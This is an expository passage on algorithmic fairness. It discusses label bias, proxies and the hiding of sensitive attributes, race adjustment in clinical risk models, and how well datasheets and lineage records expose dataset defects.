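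One possible reason is errors in the NIH labels, which a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Such a program may label a patient healthy because the report contains the phrase "no change from previous". Weng and colleagues found evidence that "no finding" labels are often wrong, and more often in NIH than in CheXpert. Label errors matter for the main comparison too, because the test data that Ceccon and colleagues call "unbiased" are just random samples of the original datasets. Their experiments therefore measure the effect of adding errors to labels that already contained an unknown number of them.

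Ceccon and colleagues also did not test changes over time, so their ranking can't show whether outdated records do more or less harm than wrong labels.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose summarising a dataset's defects in a Data Bias Profile of three numbers that anyone with the data can calculate.

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. In Folktables it is 89% − 11%, or 0.78.
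- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias, by measuring how much better a model separates positives from negatives in one group than in the other.
- sAUC measures proxy strength.

The separation difference is the average of two differences. The first is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group. The second is the probability that the model ranks an advantaged positive above a disadvantaged negative, minus the probability that it ranks a disadvantaged positive above an advantaged negative. If the two AUCs are 0.80 and 0.76 and the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.70, the separation difference is (0.04 + 0.20)/2 = 0.12.

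When the researchers added one defect at a time, the corresponding number generally rose and the other two stayed fairly stable. But in COMPAS, the separation difference hardly changed when they switched labels. The profile also doesn't define a level at which a number should cause concern, and a representation difference of 0.78 is not a defect if the population has the same make-up.

A high separation difference does not prove that labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues describe the Adult data as having considerable label bias by marital status. But married people have much higher incomes, and the features almost reveal who is married. A model will therefore easily rank a married high earner above an unmarried low earner, but will often fail to rank an unmarried high earner above a married low earner. This could produce a large separation difference even if every income were correct. The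 researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

A low value also doesn't prove that the labels are right. If loan officers recorded every freelancer in group B as a defaulter, a model could predict those records perfectly, and the false labels would make group B look easy to classify.

Parikh and colleagues found a similar limit when they checked outlines of faces for errors without using the correct outlines. They trained models on part of the data, then looked in the rest for pixels where the model confidently disagreed with the annotator. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the suspected error rate was 15.0 per cent for women and about 3 per cent for men, and the method correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small. When all of the women's outlines were too small, the signal weakened because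 the models had learned to draw women's outlines too small.

Biased labels can also exaggerate a gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports a demographic parity gap of 8.0 points that grew to 10.6 when measured with biased labels. Without some trusted labels, an auditor can't know which way to correct the result. Ceccon and colleagues therefore recommend prioritizing testing over training when carefully labelled records from a disadvantaged group are scarce. That is sensible when the group follows much the same pattern as everyone else, but a group with a different pattern needs records for both.

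## Does hiding the sensitive attribute and its proxies make a model fairer?

Wrong labels do a group more harm when the features reveal who belongs to it, so hiding that information seems like an obvious remedy. A lender can leave the race column out of its data. It can also drop features that reveal race, such as postcodes, or keep them but alter their values. If it uses a neural network, it can train the network to produce latent representations that carry no information about race. The opposite approach is to give the model the race column so that it can allow for differences between the groups.

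Ceccon and colleagues describe removing proxies as a popular way to improve fairness, and note that policymakers may expect developers to do it. Whether it helps depends on why the model was unfair. Hiding group membership can stop a model from learning a bias in the labels. It can also stop the model from learning something true about the group, or leave it to estimate group membership from the remaining features.

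### Omitted variable bias

When a model lacks a variable that affects the outcome, it attributes that variable's effect to correlated features. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) illustrates it with salaries that depend on education and also, unfairly, on ethnicity.

Suppose an employer pays £2,000 more for each extra year of education and £6,000 less to immigrants, who have two years less education on average. An analyst fits a straight line to the salaries of four equally common kinds of employee, first without the ethnicity column and then with it.

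| | Actual salary | Predicted without ethnicity | Fitted with ethnicity, which is then neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant, 10 years of education | £20,000 | £20,000 | £23,000 |
| Immigrant, 12 years | £24,000 | £27,000 | £27,000 |
| Native, 12 years | £30,000 | £27,000 | £27,000 |
| Native, 14 years | £34,000 | £34,000 | £31,000 |
| Gap between the groups' averages | £10,000 | £7,000 | £4,000 |

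Without the ethnicity column, the line values a year of education at £3,500 instead of £2,000, because people with less education are more often immigrants. At the employer's own rate, education accounts for only £4,000 of the gap. Deleting the column therefore removed half of the £6,000 penalty and hid the other half in the value of education. If *x* is the feature that remains, *s* the missing attribute and β its effect, then

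estimated weight of *x* = true weight + β × Cov(*x*, *s*) / Var(*x*).

Here *s* is 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives. The covariance is −0.5 and the variance is 2, so the extra weight is −6,000 × (−0.25) = £1,500.

For the last column, the analyst included ethnicity when fitting the line, then gave everyone the same average value for it when making predictions. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) proposes the same approach for classifiers and reports only a small loss of accuracy on several real datasets. The approach works in the example because the whole ethnic difference at a given level of education is unfair. If some of that difference came from experience that the files don't record, the approach would remove a real difference too.

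Auditors can use the same comparison to look for proxies, as Michael Tschantz explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). If a feature's weight shrinks once the model receives the sensitive attribute, the feature was partly acting as a proxy for it. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied this test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. With the standard formula for the uncertainty of the change, the test flagged no insurer, but that formula treats the two regressions as independent even though both describe the same prices. With a corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and exceeded the paper's size threshold for 16. Because the data describe postal areas rather than individual customers, they illustrate the method but can't settle whether any insurer discriminates.

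### Biased scores in master's admissions

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) compared several ways of hiding gender when the labels are biased. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then created biased ones by adding about *b* points to each man's score and subtracting about *b* from each woman's.

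They used a commercial embedding model to convert the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They left out the gender column and trained a regression model on the biased scores. Leaving out the column hid almost nothing, since a second model could predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 per cent.

To measure the bias, Isley and colleagues had a language model write a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns and other signs of gender. They then took the average predicted score for the male versions minus that for the female versions. They prove that

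bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × (π_male − π_female).

The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the original scores. It was −0.64, which means that this model favoured the female versions. Each π is the average probability, given the features, that the applicant is a man, and it was 0.91 higher for the male versions than for the female ones. With *b* = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favour of men. If the features carried no information about gender, the two probabilities would be equal and the bias would equal the baseline.

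At *b* = 0.35 the two parts of the formula cancel, so a test that swaps genders would not reveal any problem with a model trained on biased scores. At *b* = 2.5, almost none of the 20 per cent of applicants with the highest predictions were women.

The researchers then tried four remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Replace names, pronouns and other signs of gender with neutral words before creating the embeddings | A model could still predict gender, with an AUC of 81.3% |
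| Orthogonalization | Remove each feature's correlation with gender | Moderate bias, and a lower-scoring class than with a rubric |
| Marginalization | Average the predictions for the male and female versions | No bias when genders are swapped, but fewer women and a weaker class than with a rubric |
| Rubric embeddings | Use only features that admissions officers consider relevant | Almost no bias, and the highest-scoring and most gender-balanced class |

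With redaction, the model automatically passes the swap test, because both versions of an application become the same text. But it can still learn the bias if it can infer gender from an applicant's style or interests. Orthogonalization pushes the model towards admitting men and women at equal rates, even if the women who applied are stronger on average.

Marginalization failed because the baseline of −0.64 did not show that admissions officers favoured women. Among applicants with similar qualifications, men's original scores were 0.17 points higher than women's, a difference that could be due to chance. The embeddings had probably missed something that the officers valued and that more of the women had, so the model used gender to make up for it. Averaging the two versions removed that correction.

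The rubric consists of 396 features, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of each recommendation. Language models extracted these features from the applications. A model could predict gender from them with an AUC of only 61.7 per cent. Adding the embeddings to the rubric improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original ones, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' work on stand-in targets would suggest.

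However, the comparison favors the rubric, because Isley and colleagues built it from the guide that the officers used for scoring, and then judged every method by how well it recovered the officers' scores. An employer who can't say what makes a good manager would find it harder to write such a rubric. The bias in the comparison also depended on gender alone. When the researchers instead added points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which most often belonged to men, the rubric model admitted weaker classes as the added points increased. Hiding gender does not correct this kind of bias, because degree subject is a legitimate qualification that the rubric includes, and the model could still learn to overvalue it.

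### Amazon's hiring tool

The baseline in the admissions study shows that a model can treat men and women differently even when its labels are fair. In a model that adds up weighted features, the bias is the sum of each feature's weight times the change in that feature when someone swaps the applicant's gender. A feature that changes with gender gets a weight if it helps to predict the outcome, even if it helps only because it is correlated with something missing from the model's inputs.

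Isley and colleagues use this to reinterpret the best-known case of a biased hiring model. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon began building programs in 2014 to score job applicants. The team created 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms in résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The programs marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

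Amazon made the programs neutral to the particular terms it had found. Dastin's sources said this did not rule out other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Amazon's programs could have learned to mark down the word "women's" even if the company had treated equally experienced men and women alike, though the usual explanation is that they learned from biased hiring decisions. Suppose Amazon had fairly preferred people with experience of a certain kind of project, more of the men had it, and the programs couldn't detect it in a résumé. The word "women's" would then be a sign that an applicant lacked the experience, and the programs would mark it down.

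Isley and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and we can't tell from Dastin's report which explanation is right. The report does suggest that the programs lacked useful information of some kind, since they often recommended unqualified people and their results were almost random. The two explanations call for different remedies. An employer with biased labels needs better labels, or features that reveal less about gender. If the data lack a relevant qualification, the employer needs to add it, and deleting more words may make the predictions worse.

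### Scrubbing group information from a representation

A neural network can reconstruct a sensitive attribute from many weak clues, so some developers try to remove it from the latent representation instead of from the inputs. One method trains a second network to predict the attribute from the representation, while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that removing the attribute completely would often be harmful.

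If the representations in two groups have the same distribution, then any decision based only on them must approve the same share of each group. Removing all group information therefore enforces demographic parity. Let *q* be the share approved in both groups and π_A and π_B their base rates. A model that approves a share *q* of group A must be wrong about at least |*q* − π_A| of its members, and likewise for group B. Adding the two gives

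error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

If 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would repay, and a lender must approve the same share of each group, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Those errors can all fall in one group. If the lender approves exactly the 60 repayers among 100 people in group A, it must also approve 60 of 100 people in group B, including at least 20 who would default.

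Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The results below are for the Adult census records, after the researchers deleted half of the high earners from the group with the lower base rate. The last column is for a weaker condition, in which the representations must match only among people with the same true label.

| | Ordinary training | Group information removed | Removed among people with the same label |
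|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting income | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| AUC for detecting the group | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Demographic parity gap | 40 points | 4 points | 17 points |
| Equalized odds gap | 28 points | 40 points | 8 points |
| Gap in how far average predictions miss the true rate | 2 points | 23 points | 15 points |

Removing group information nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap but made the error rates more unequal and the predictions worse. The equalized odds gap also grew on three of the other four tabular datasets. On Dutch census records, the gap rose from 5 to 31 points.

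It fell from 15 to 11 points on COMPAS and roughly halved on both X-ray tasks, where the AUC for diagnosis dropped by only 0.01. But a classifier could still detect the group on the X-ray tasks with an AUC of at least 0.62. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from such methods because the methods left some information about the group. Every model they trained in the ordinary way encoded more about the group than it needed, so removing some of that information can help.

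Matching representations only among people with the same label guarantees equalized odds if the match is exact, and it lets approval rates differ when base rates do. It reduced the equalized odds gap in six of the seven cases, and AUC fell by no more than 0.03. The exception was the violent crime dataset, where one of the matched groups had fewer than 80 records. The match also holds when only the base rates change, for the reason Asiaee and Aryan give. When Parikh and colleagues trained models on groups with equal base rates and tested them on groups with very unequal ones, the equalized odds gap stayed at 5 points or less.

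This weaker condition has drawbacks too. In the Adult data, it made scores mean different things in different groups, as the last row of the table shows. It can also hide real differences among people who share a label. If patients in group B usually see a doctor later and are sicker when they do, matching the two groups' representations would give a severely ill patient in group B the same representation as a moderately ill one in group A.

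The argument against removing group information depends on the labels being right. If group B's base rate is lower because repayments were wrongly recorded as defaults, some decisions that the formula counts as errors are correct. The researchers also created most of the differences in base rates by deleting positive records, so removing group information may do less harm where base rates are closer.

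### Blind models that aim for parity

Some methods use the sensitive attribute in training to enforce parity but withhold it from the finished model. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show how this can go wrong. They simulated 2,000 job applicants and past hiring decisions based on work experience alone. Men had about 11 years of experience on average and women about 5, and women had longer hair. When the researchers required nearly equal hiring rates, the model began to favour long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men who had less.

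Because gender was not one of its inputs, the model could meet the requirement only by favoring people whose other features resembled those of women. As a result, the benefits went to the wrong people within each group.

The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a computer science master's programme, after the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC of 0.59). Forcing men's and women's admission rates closer together made the model reject 43 people it would otherwise have admitted, including 5 women whose applications resembled men's.

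Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to achieve a given degree of demographic parity is to estimate each person's chances as well as possible, using the sensitive attribute, and then set a separate threshold for each group. This preserves the ranking within each group. In the admissions data, the blind method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6 per cent of men's, while separate thresholds could make the rates equal with less than a 1-point loss of accuracy. But separate thresholds openly treat men and women differently. The proof also assumes that the estimated chances are right, and they aren't when the model has learned from biased labels.

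### Altering a proxy instead of deleting it

A lender that deletes a proxy also loses any other information it carries about repayment. Nirek Sharma, who tests for proxies by looking for values concentrated in one group, proposes altering the feature until it passes. For example, a lender could cap the recorded length of applicants' credit histories, so that very long histories no longer reveal who is old.

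His feature adjuster is a small model that calculates a correction for each person from that person's other features, and the lender adds it to the original value. Training looks for corrections that minimise

*M*² + λ × the average squared correction,

where *M* approximates the highest share of group members in any region of the feature's values. A larger λ keeps the feature closer to its original form. The lender needs to know or estimate people's group membership to train the adjuster, but not to use it.

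In tests on artificial data, all three features that had failed the proxy test passed it after adjustment. When the features strongly predicted the outcome, the adjusted versions kept 68 to 90 per cent of the AUC that the originals had added. Sharma also adjusted education in the Californian census records, where his test had flagged it as a proxy for "some other race". Deleting education reduced the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster cut the highest share of group members from 29 to 16 per cent and kept about three-quarters of the AUC that deletion lost. Random noise that cut the share to 20 per cent lost as much AUC as deleting education.

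The adjuster preserves so much because it removes less than it appears to. It calculates each correction from features that the lender's model also receives, so a flexible enough model could calculate the same correction and subtract it to recover the original value. Together, the features reveal exactly as much about the group as before, so passing the proxy test shows only that the altered feature reveals less by itself. The experiments also don't test whether decisions become fairer.

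### Keeping race where records are poorer

Sometimes a model needs the sensitive attribute because the same feature means different things in different groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) gives the example of graduates whose parents did not go to college. They may have lower grades than other graduates with the same potential, and a model trained with data on whether graduates' parents went to college can learn to account for this difference.

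Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, make this case for medical records of unequal quality. A family history of colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, but some patients don't know their relatives' illnesses and some doctors don't ask. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, which covers 522,105 primary care patients in the United States, found that the completeness of these records varied with sex, race and preferred language. A record that shows no family history is therefore less reassuring for a patient from a group with less complete records.

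Zink and colleagues used data from a study of 77,836 adults in the American South. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9 against 8.4 per cent), though slightly more of them developed the disease within ten years. A reported family history was associated with 74 per cent higher odds of cancer among white participants and no measurable difference among Black participants. A model without race averaged these two effects, so it gave family history too little weight for white people and too much for Black people.

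The researchers then added race to the model and let the effect of family history differ between the groups. Black participants now made up 74.4 per cent of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1 per cent. The model without race had underestimated their risk, which could have led to fewer Black patients being offered screening. The changes barely improved the model's ability to rank patients by risk, with overall AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

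Poor records probably explain only a small part of that shift. In the new model, Black participants with no reported family history had 38 per cent higher odds of cancer than white participants with none. If 5 per cent of these Black participants actually had a family history, and it raised their odds by 80 per cent, the group's risk would rise by only about 4 per cent. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that leaving out race can hide a real difference in risk than it does that poor records caused the difference.

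### Does adding race improve medical decisions?

Including race in a model can help a group on one measure and harm it on another. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients who had surgery in southern California. They compared models with and without race, flagging anyone whose predicted risk of recurrence within three years was at least 5 per cent.

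| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

When the model included race, it missed fewer recurrences in every minority group but more among white patients, and the largest gap between groups in false-alarm rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. A hospital that considers a missed recurrence much worse than an unnecessary test might accept the wider gap. The estimates for the smaller groups are uncertain, since only about 60 Asian or Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence. Training a separate model for each group lowered AUC in every group, probably because each model had too few records.

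Even a large improvement in predictions may change few decisions. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used national survey data on about 18,000 Americans. Among Asian people whose risk of diabetes a race-blind model put at 1 per cent, about 2 per cent had it. Adding race to the model largely corrected such errors. But when screening was recommended above a risk of 1.5 per cent, 84 per cent of Asian people and at least 93 per cent of people in each other group got the same recommendation with or without race in the model. The people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of screening roughly balance. If a screening test costs $100, adding race was worth about $1.50 per person on average and nearly $8 per Asian person.

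Coots and colleagues conclude that reasons to avoid using race, such as the loss of patients' trust, could outweigh a benefit of this size. Their argument doesn't extend to scarce treatments. If the health system could screen only the riskiest half of Americans, some people just below the cut-off would gain a lot from screening, and including race would benefit minority patients about ten times as much.

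Critics of race adjustment often point to a formula for kidney function. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes how the formula raised estimates for Black patients by about 16 per cent, based on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle. This made the patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants.

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), by Charles Manski, defends using race to predict patients' risk of disease. Manski argues that leaving race out harms patients whenever doing so leads to a worse decision, and that a risk score must predict accurately but doesn't need a causal explanation of why race predicts disease. He accepts that many patients find the practice offensive but thinks abandoning it for that reason would be a serious mistake.

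Manski's argument is strongest when the recorded outcomes are accurate. If doctors miss a disease more often in Black patients, a model given race will learn that Black patients have the disease less often, and will learn this more precisely than a model that has to infer race from other features. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that race adjustments may not help when the label is biased. Their own study combined follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records, and they checked that the main result held under other definitions of the outcome. A hospital with only its own diagnoses would need to find out how many cases it misses in each group before adding race to a model.

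## What do datasheets and lineage records reveal about a dataset?

A hospital can judge how many illnesses its records miss only if it knows who made each diagnosis and on what evidence. The people who train a model often had no part in collecting the data, so they depend on what the collectors wrote down about its provenance, meaning where the data came from and who collected it, when and how. A datasheet is a document describing the finished dataset, while a lineage record is a log of each step that turned the source data into a training set.

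### The questions in a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators write its datasheet by answering seven groups of questions in their own words.

The first group, motivation, covers why the creators made the dataset, for whom, and who funded it. A file that a lender built to decide which late payers to chase may be poorly suited to deciding who gets a loan.

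The questions on composition are the most useful for finding missing groups. They cover what each record represents, how many records there are, what the label is and any known errors. If the dataset is a sample, its creators should name the larger set and explain how they checked that the sample represents it. If the dataset identifies groups, such as by age or sex, they should give each group's share of the records.

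In a datasheet's collection section, the creators explain whether they observed each piece of information directly, relied on what people reported or inferred it with a model, and whether anyone verified it. They give both the dates of collection and the dates the data describe, since these can differ, as when someone downloads twenty-year-old news articles. They also state who collected the data and what they were paid, whether there was an ethical review, and whether the people in the data knew about the collection and consented to it.

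The fourth group covers cleaning and labelling, including which records the creators removed and whether they kept the raw data. The fifth covers uses, including tasks the dataset should not be used for and anything about its composition that could lead to unfair treatment of a group of people. The last two cover distribution (licences and legal restrictions) and maintenance (who corrects errors and what happens to old versions).

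Gebru and colleagues put the legal and ethical questions in a separate section in an early draft of their datasheet. When they tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid that section, so the researchers moved its questions to the relevant stages of the work. They also reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no. They advise dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan is still easy to change, and they oppose automating the answers because writing them is supposed to make the creators think.

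### Shorter, specialised and machine-readable formats

Several other formats appeared at about the same time. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed for language data, can include facts such as the annotators' native language or social background. Such facts would have been useful to know about the tweet collections whose annotators misjudged African American English. Dataset nutrition labels present a short standard summary, like the panel on a food packet. Google's data cards are a lighter version of the datasheet. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) extends the datasheet to speech recordings.

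All of these can contain long stretches of prose, and *TEDI* (2025) points out that extracting facts from prose is slow. Croissant is a format that programs can read. Its four layers hold general information (such as the licence), a list of the files, the way the files are organised into records, and the meaning of the data. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three popular websites for sharing datasets, all use it. A developer could use such metadata to search thousands of datasets for a particular field, which would take far too long with datasheets. However, metadata that programs can read may still be inaccurate.

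### Tracing a missing group to a filter

Gebru and colleagues did not design datasheets to track provenance or versions. Mushkani (2026) writes in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* that datasheets summarise a dataset but do not link a particular contribution to the changes that followed from it. Lineage records supply these links.

Lineage records often follow PROV, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that describes a history using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as one version of a file. An activity happens over time, such as running a filter, and uses one entity and generates another. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. Anyone with the finished file can follow the links back to the activity that generated it, then to the file that activity used, and so on to the source.

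Suppose a lender exports 10,000 past loans and prepares them for training in three steps. Each row below is an activity, with counts for the file it generated.

| Activity | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export past loans | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Remove duplicates | 8,910 | 990 | 10.0% |
| Drop records with a blank field | 8,019 | 198 | 2.4% |
| Drop loans less than a year old | 6,415 | 158 | 2.4% |

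The third row shows that the filter dropped a tenth of group A's records and four-fifths of group B's. Perhaps the blank field was the length of the borrower's credit history, and many people in group B had none on file because they had recently arrived in the country.

The log shows this only because somebody counted each group separately, which PROV doesn't require. A log of totals would show only that the filter removed 17 per cent of the records, which wouldn't seem unusual. Someone who had only the final file would see that group B was scarce but not why, and might conclude that few of its members had borrowed.

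Because the log identifies the filter's input file and script, the lender can return to that file and keep the incomplete records, marking each blank as missing. That is better than giving extra weight to the remaining 158 people, who all have a credit history and so can't represent those who don't. However, the blank then becomes a proxy for group membership, because Group B accounts for 47 per cent of the records with a blank but 10 per cent of all records.

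Simple counts by label before and after each step would also have exposed the faulty filter in ProPublica's COMPAS file, and a table of labels by source would have shown that one study in the skin-lesion collection supplied only benign images.

### Which defects the records can expose

A good record should contain some trace of each of the four defects. Bad labels have two rows because a label can be incorrect or can measure the wrong thing.

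| Defect | Entry that would expose it | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records about a group | Counts by group, at the source and after each filter | Whether the people included are typical of the group |
| Wrong labels | Who or what assigned each label, and how anyone checked it | How many labels are wrong, and in which group |
| A label that measures the wrong thing | The exact definition of the label | Whether it tracks what matters equally well in every group |
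| Outdated records | The dates that the records describe | Whether anything relevant has changed since |
| Proxies | The list of features and the source of each | How much the features reveal in combination |

Sometimes one line of documentation is enough to reveal a problem with a label. Anyone who reads that COMPAS predicts arrests, or that the care management tool predicts costs, can see that these labels don't directly measure crime or health needs. But readers can't learn from that line how much harm the choice of label will do, or to whom. For the care management tool, finding out required comparing patients' health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

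Datasheets and lineage records are weakest on label errors and on proxies that work in combination, because a dataset's creators can document only what they know. If clerks record repayments as defaults more often for group B and nobody has noticed, a datasheet written in good faith will describe a careful process run by trained staff. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, descriptions of the housing and application columns would not lead a reader to expect that the two together reveal most people's group. A datasheet could report proxy strength or the other numbers in the Data Bias Profile, but only if someone first calculated them from the data.

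Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to show that validity is lacking. They add that finding bias often requires knowing people's race or sex, which the dataset's creators may not have recorded, for privacy or other reasons.

### What dataset creators write down

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), first presented in 2023, examined the download pages of the 25 most popular datasets on each of four websites. Very few of the 100 pages contained more than half of the information the researchers looked for. These are some of the entries they checked.

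| Entry | Share of datasets that have it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have used the dataset | 95% |
| Number of records | 90% |
| How the creators obtained the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling procedures | 39% |
| Dates of collection | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

The pages were most complete on how to use the data and least complete on the details that would expose a defect. For four datasets in five, the page did not show when the creators had collected the records. Some of the missing details may be in academic papers, which the study did not examine. Popular datasets also tend to be old, and many were released before documenting data was common, but their creators or hosts could have added the information later.

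Dataset cards on Hugging Face, which offers creators a template, are also patchy. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets, or 28 per cent, had a card with any content in July 2022. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) put the share at 31 per cent in March 2023, when the site had 24,065 datasets. These counts are now more than three years old.

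The overall share understates how often users get a dataset with a card, because datasets with cards accounted for 95 per cent of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 per cent had filled in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text. Yang and colleagues cite a Hugging Face study in which people found limitations the hardest part to write.

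*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) audited the documentation of 16 resources for testing models (11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images). Two people scored each resource on six criteria. A resource got 0 for a criterion if the information was absent, 1 if the documents mentioned it and 2 if an outsider could inspect it, for example in a data field or a written protocol.

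All 16 benchmarks scored 2 for documenting the origin of their content. All 16 also mentioned whom or what the results were meant to apply to, and nine mentioned the annotators, but none gave details on either point that an outsider could check. A hospital could therefore learn that a medical benchmark came from professional examinations, but not whether a model's good performance on it is relevant to the hospital's own patients. A documentation score below 2 shows only that the public documents lack detail, and the benchmark may still suit the purpose.

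Medical datasets are poorly documented too. Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, scored four well-known collections of medical images on five kinds of provenance information: who annotated each image, their credentials, the tool they used, the date, and whether anyone reviewed the work. The collections scored 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 out of 5, an average of about 8 per cent.

Muthu and Shalen propose VIDS as a standard for such collections, and their scoring measures how closely a dataset already follows it, so a collection in the VIDS format scores 100 per cent by design. The scoring also requires machine-readable provenance for every annotation. CheXpert, the collection of chest X-rays labelled by a program that reads radiologists' reports, scored zero. Yet it has a datasheet, which *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) included in a sample chosen for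 its quality. The 8 per cent is best read as a sign that almost nobody can trace a single label in these collections to the person or program that made it. This matters for fairness because, without such a trace, an auditor can't check whether one annotator or one version of a program made most of the errors for a particular group.

### Does documentation change what developers do?

There is little direct evidence. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. All the engineers received a description of the problem and 171 photographs, and 11 chosen at random also received a datasheet. Boyd had picked the photographs so that about 71 per cent showed men and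 89 per cent showed people who appeared white. The engineers spent up to about 25 minutes exploring the material while thinking aloud.

Engineers with the datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and they relied on it heavily when working out what a problem involved. This is encouraging because the engineers without it had the same photographs and could have seen the imbalance themselves.

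However, Boyd's datasheet stated that the data were heavily white and male. The experiment therefore shows that engineers take in a warning when they get one, but most real documents contain no such warning. The session ended with a plan instead of a trained model, so it can't show whether the engineers would have built a fairer system. It took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which could have made both groups more alert to race than usual. The groups had only 11 and 12 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

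Download figures are weaker evidence. Datasets with good cards are more popular, but people may document a dataset more carefully because many others use it. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict downloads from the text of a card, and its predictions fell by 1.85 per cent when they deleted the section on how to use the data. They did not study how deleting it affected actual users.

*Right the docs* (2023), a study of documentation for voice data, points out that a document reduces bias only if somebody acts on it, for instance by rebalancing the training set or gathering more varied recordings. A hospital could make this part of its procedures by refusing to train a model until someone has approved the counts for each group.

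### Objections to keeping records

Documentation takes time, and the person who writes it is seldom the one who benefits. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet always takes work to create, and that it may expose a company to legal risk or reveal trade secrets, but argue that it saves answering the same questions repeatedly and lets careful creators stand out. These benefits may not persuade a busy team, and Peng and colleagues cite research which found that organisations give their staff little incentive to write such documents.

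Websites that host datasets can easily change what gets documented. In the study of 100 datasets, 92 per cent of those on Hugging Face recommended how to divide the records between training and testing, compared with 8 to 12 per cent on the other three sites. Every dataset on two of the other sites had a licence, but only 48 per cent of those on Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to what each site's form includes. A required field for collection dates might improve documentation more than another appeal to good practice, and legal duties to document data could have a similar effect.

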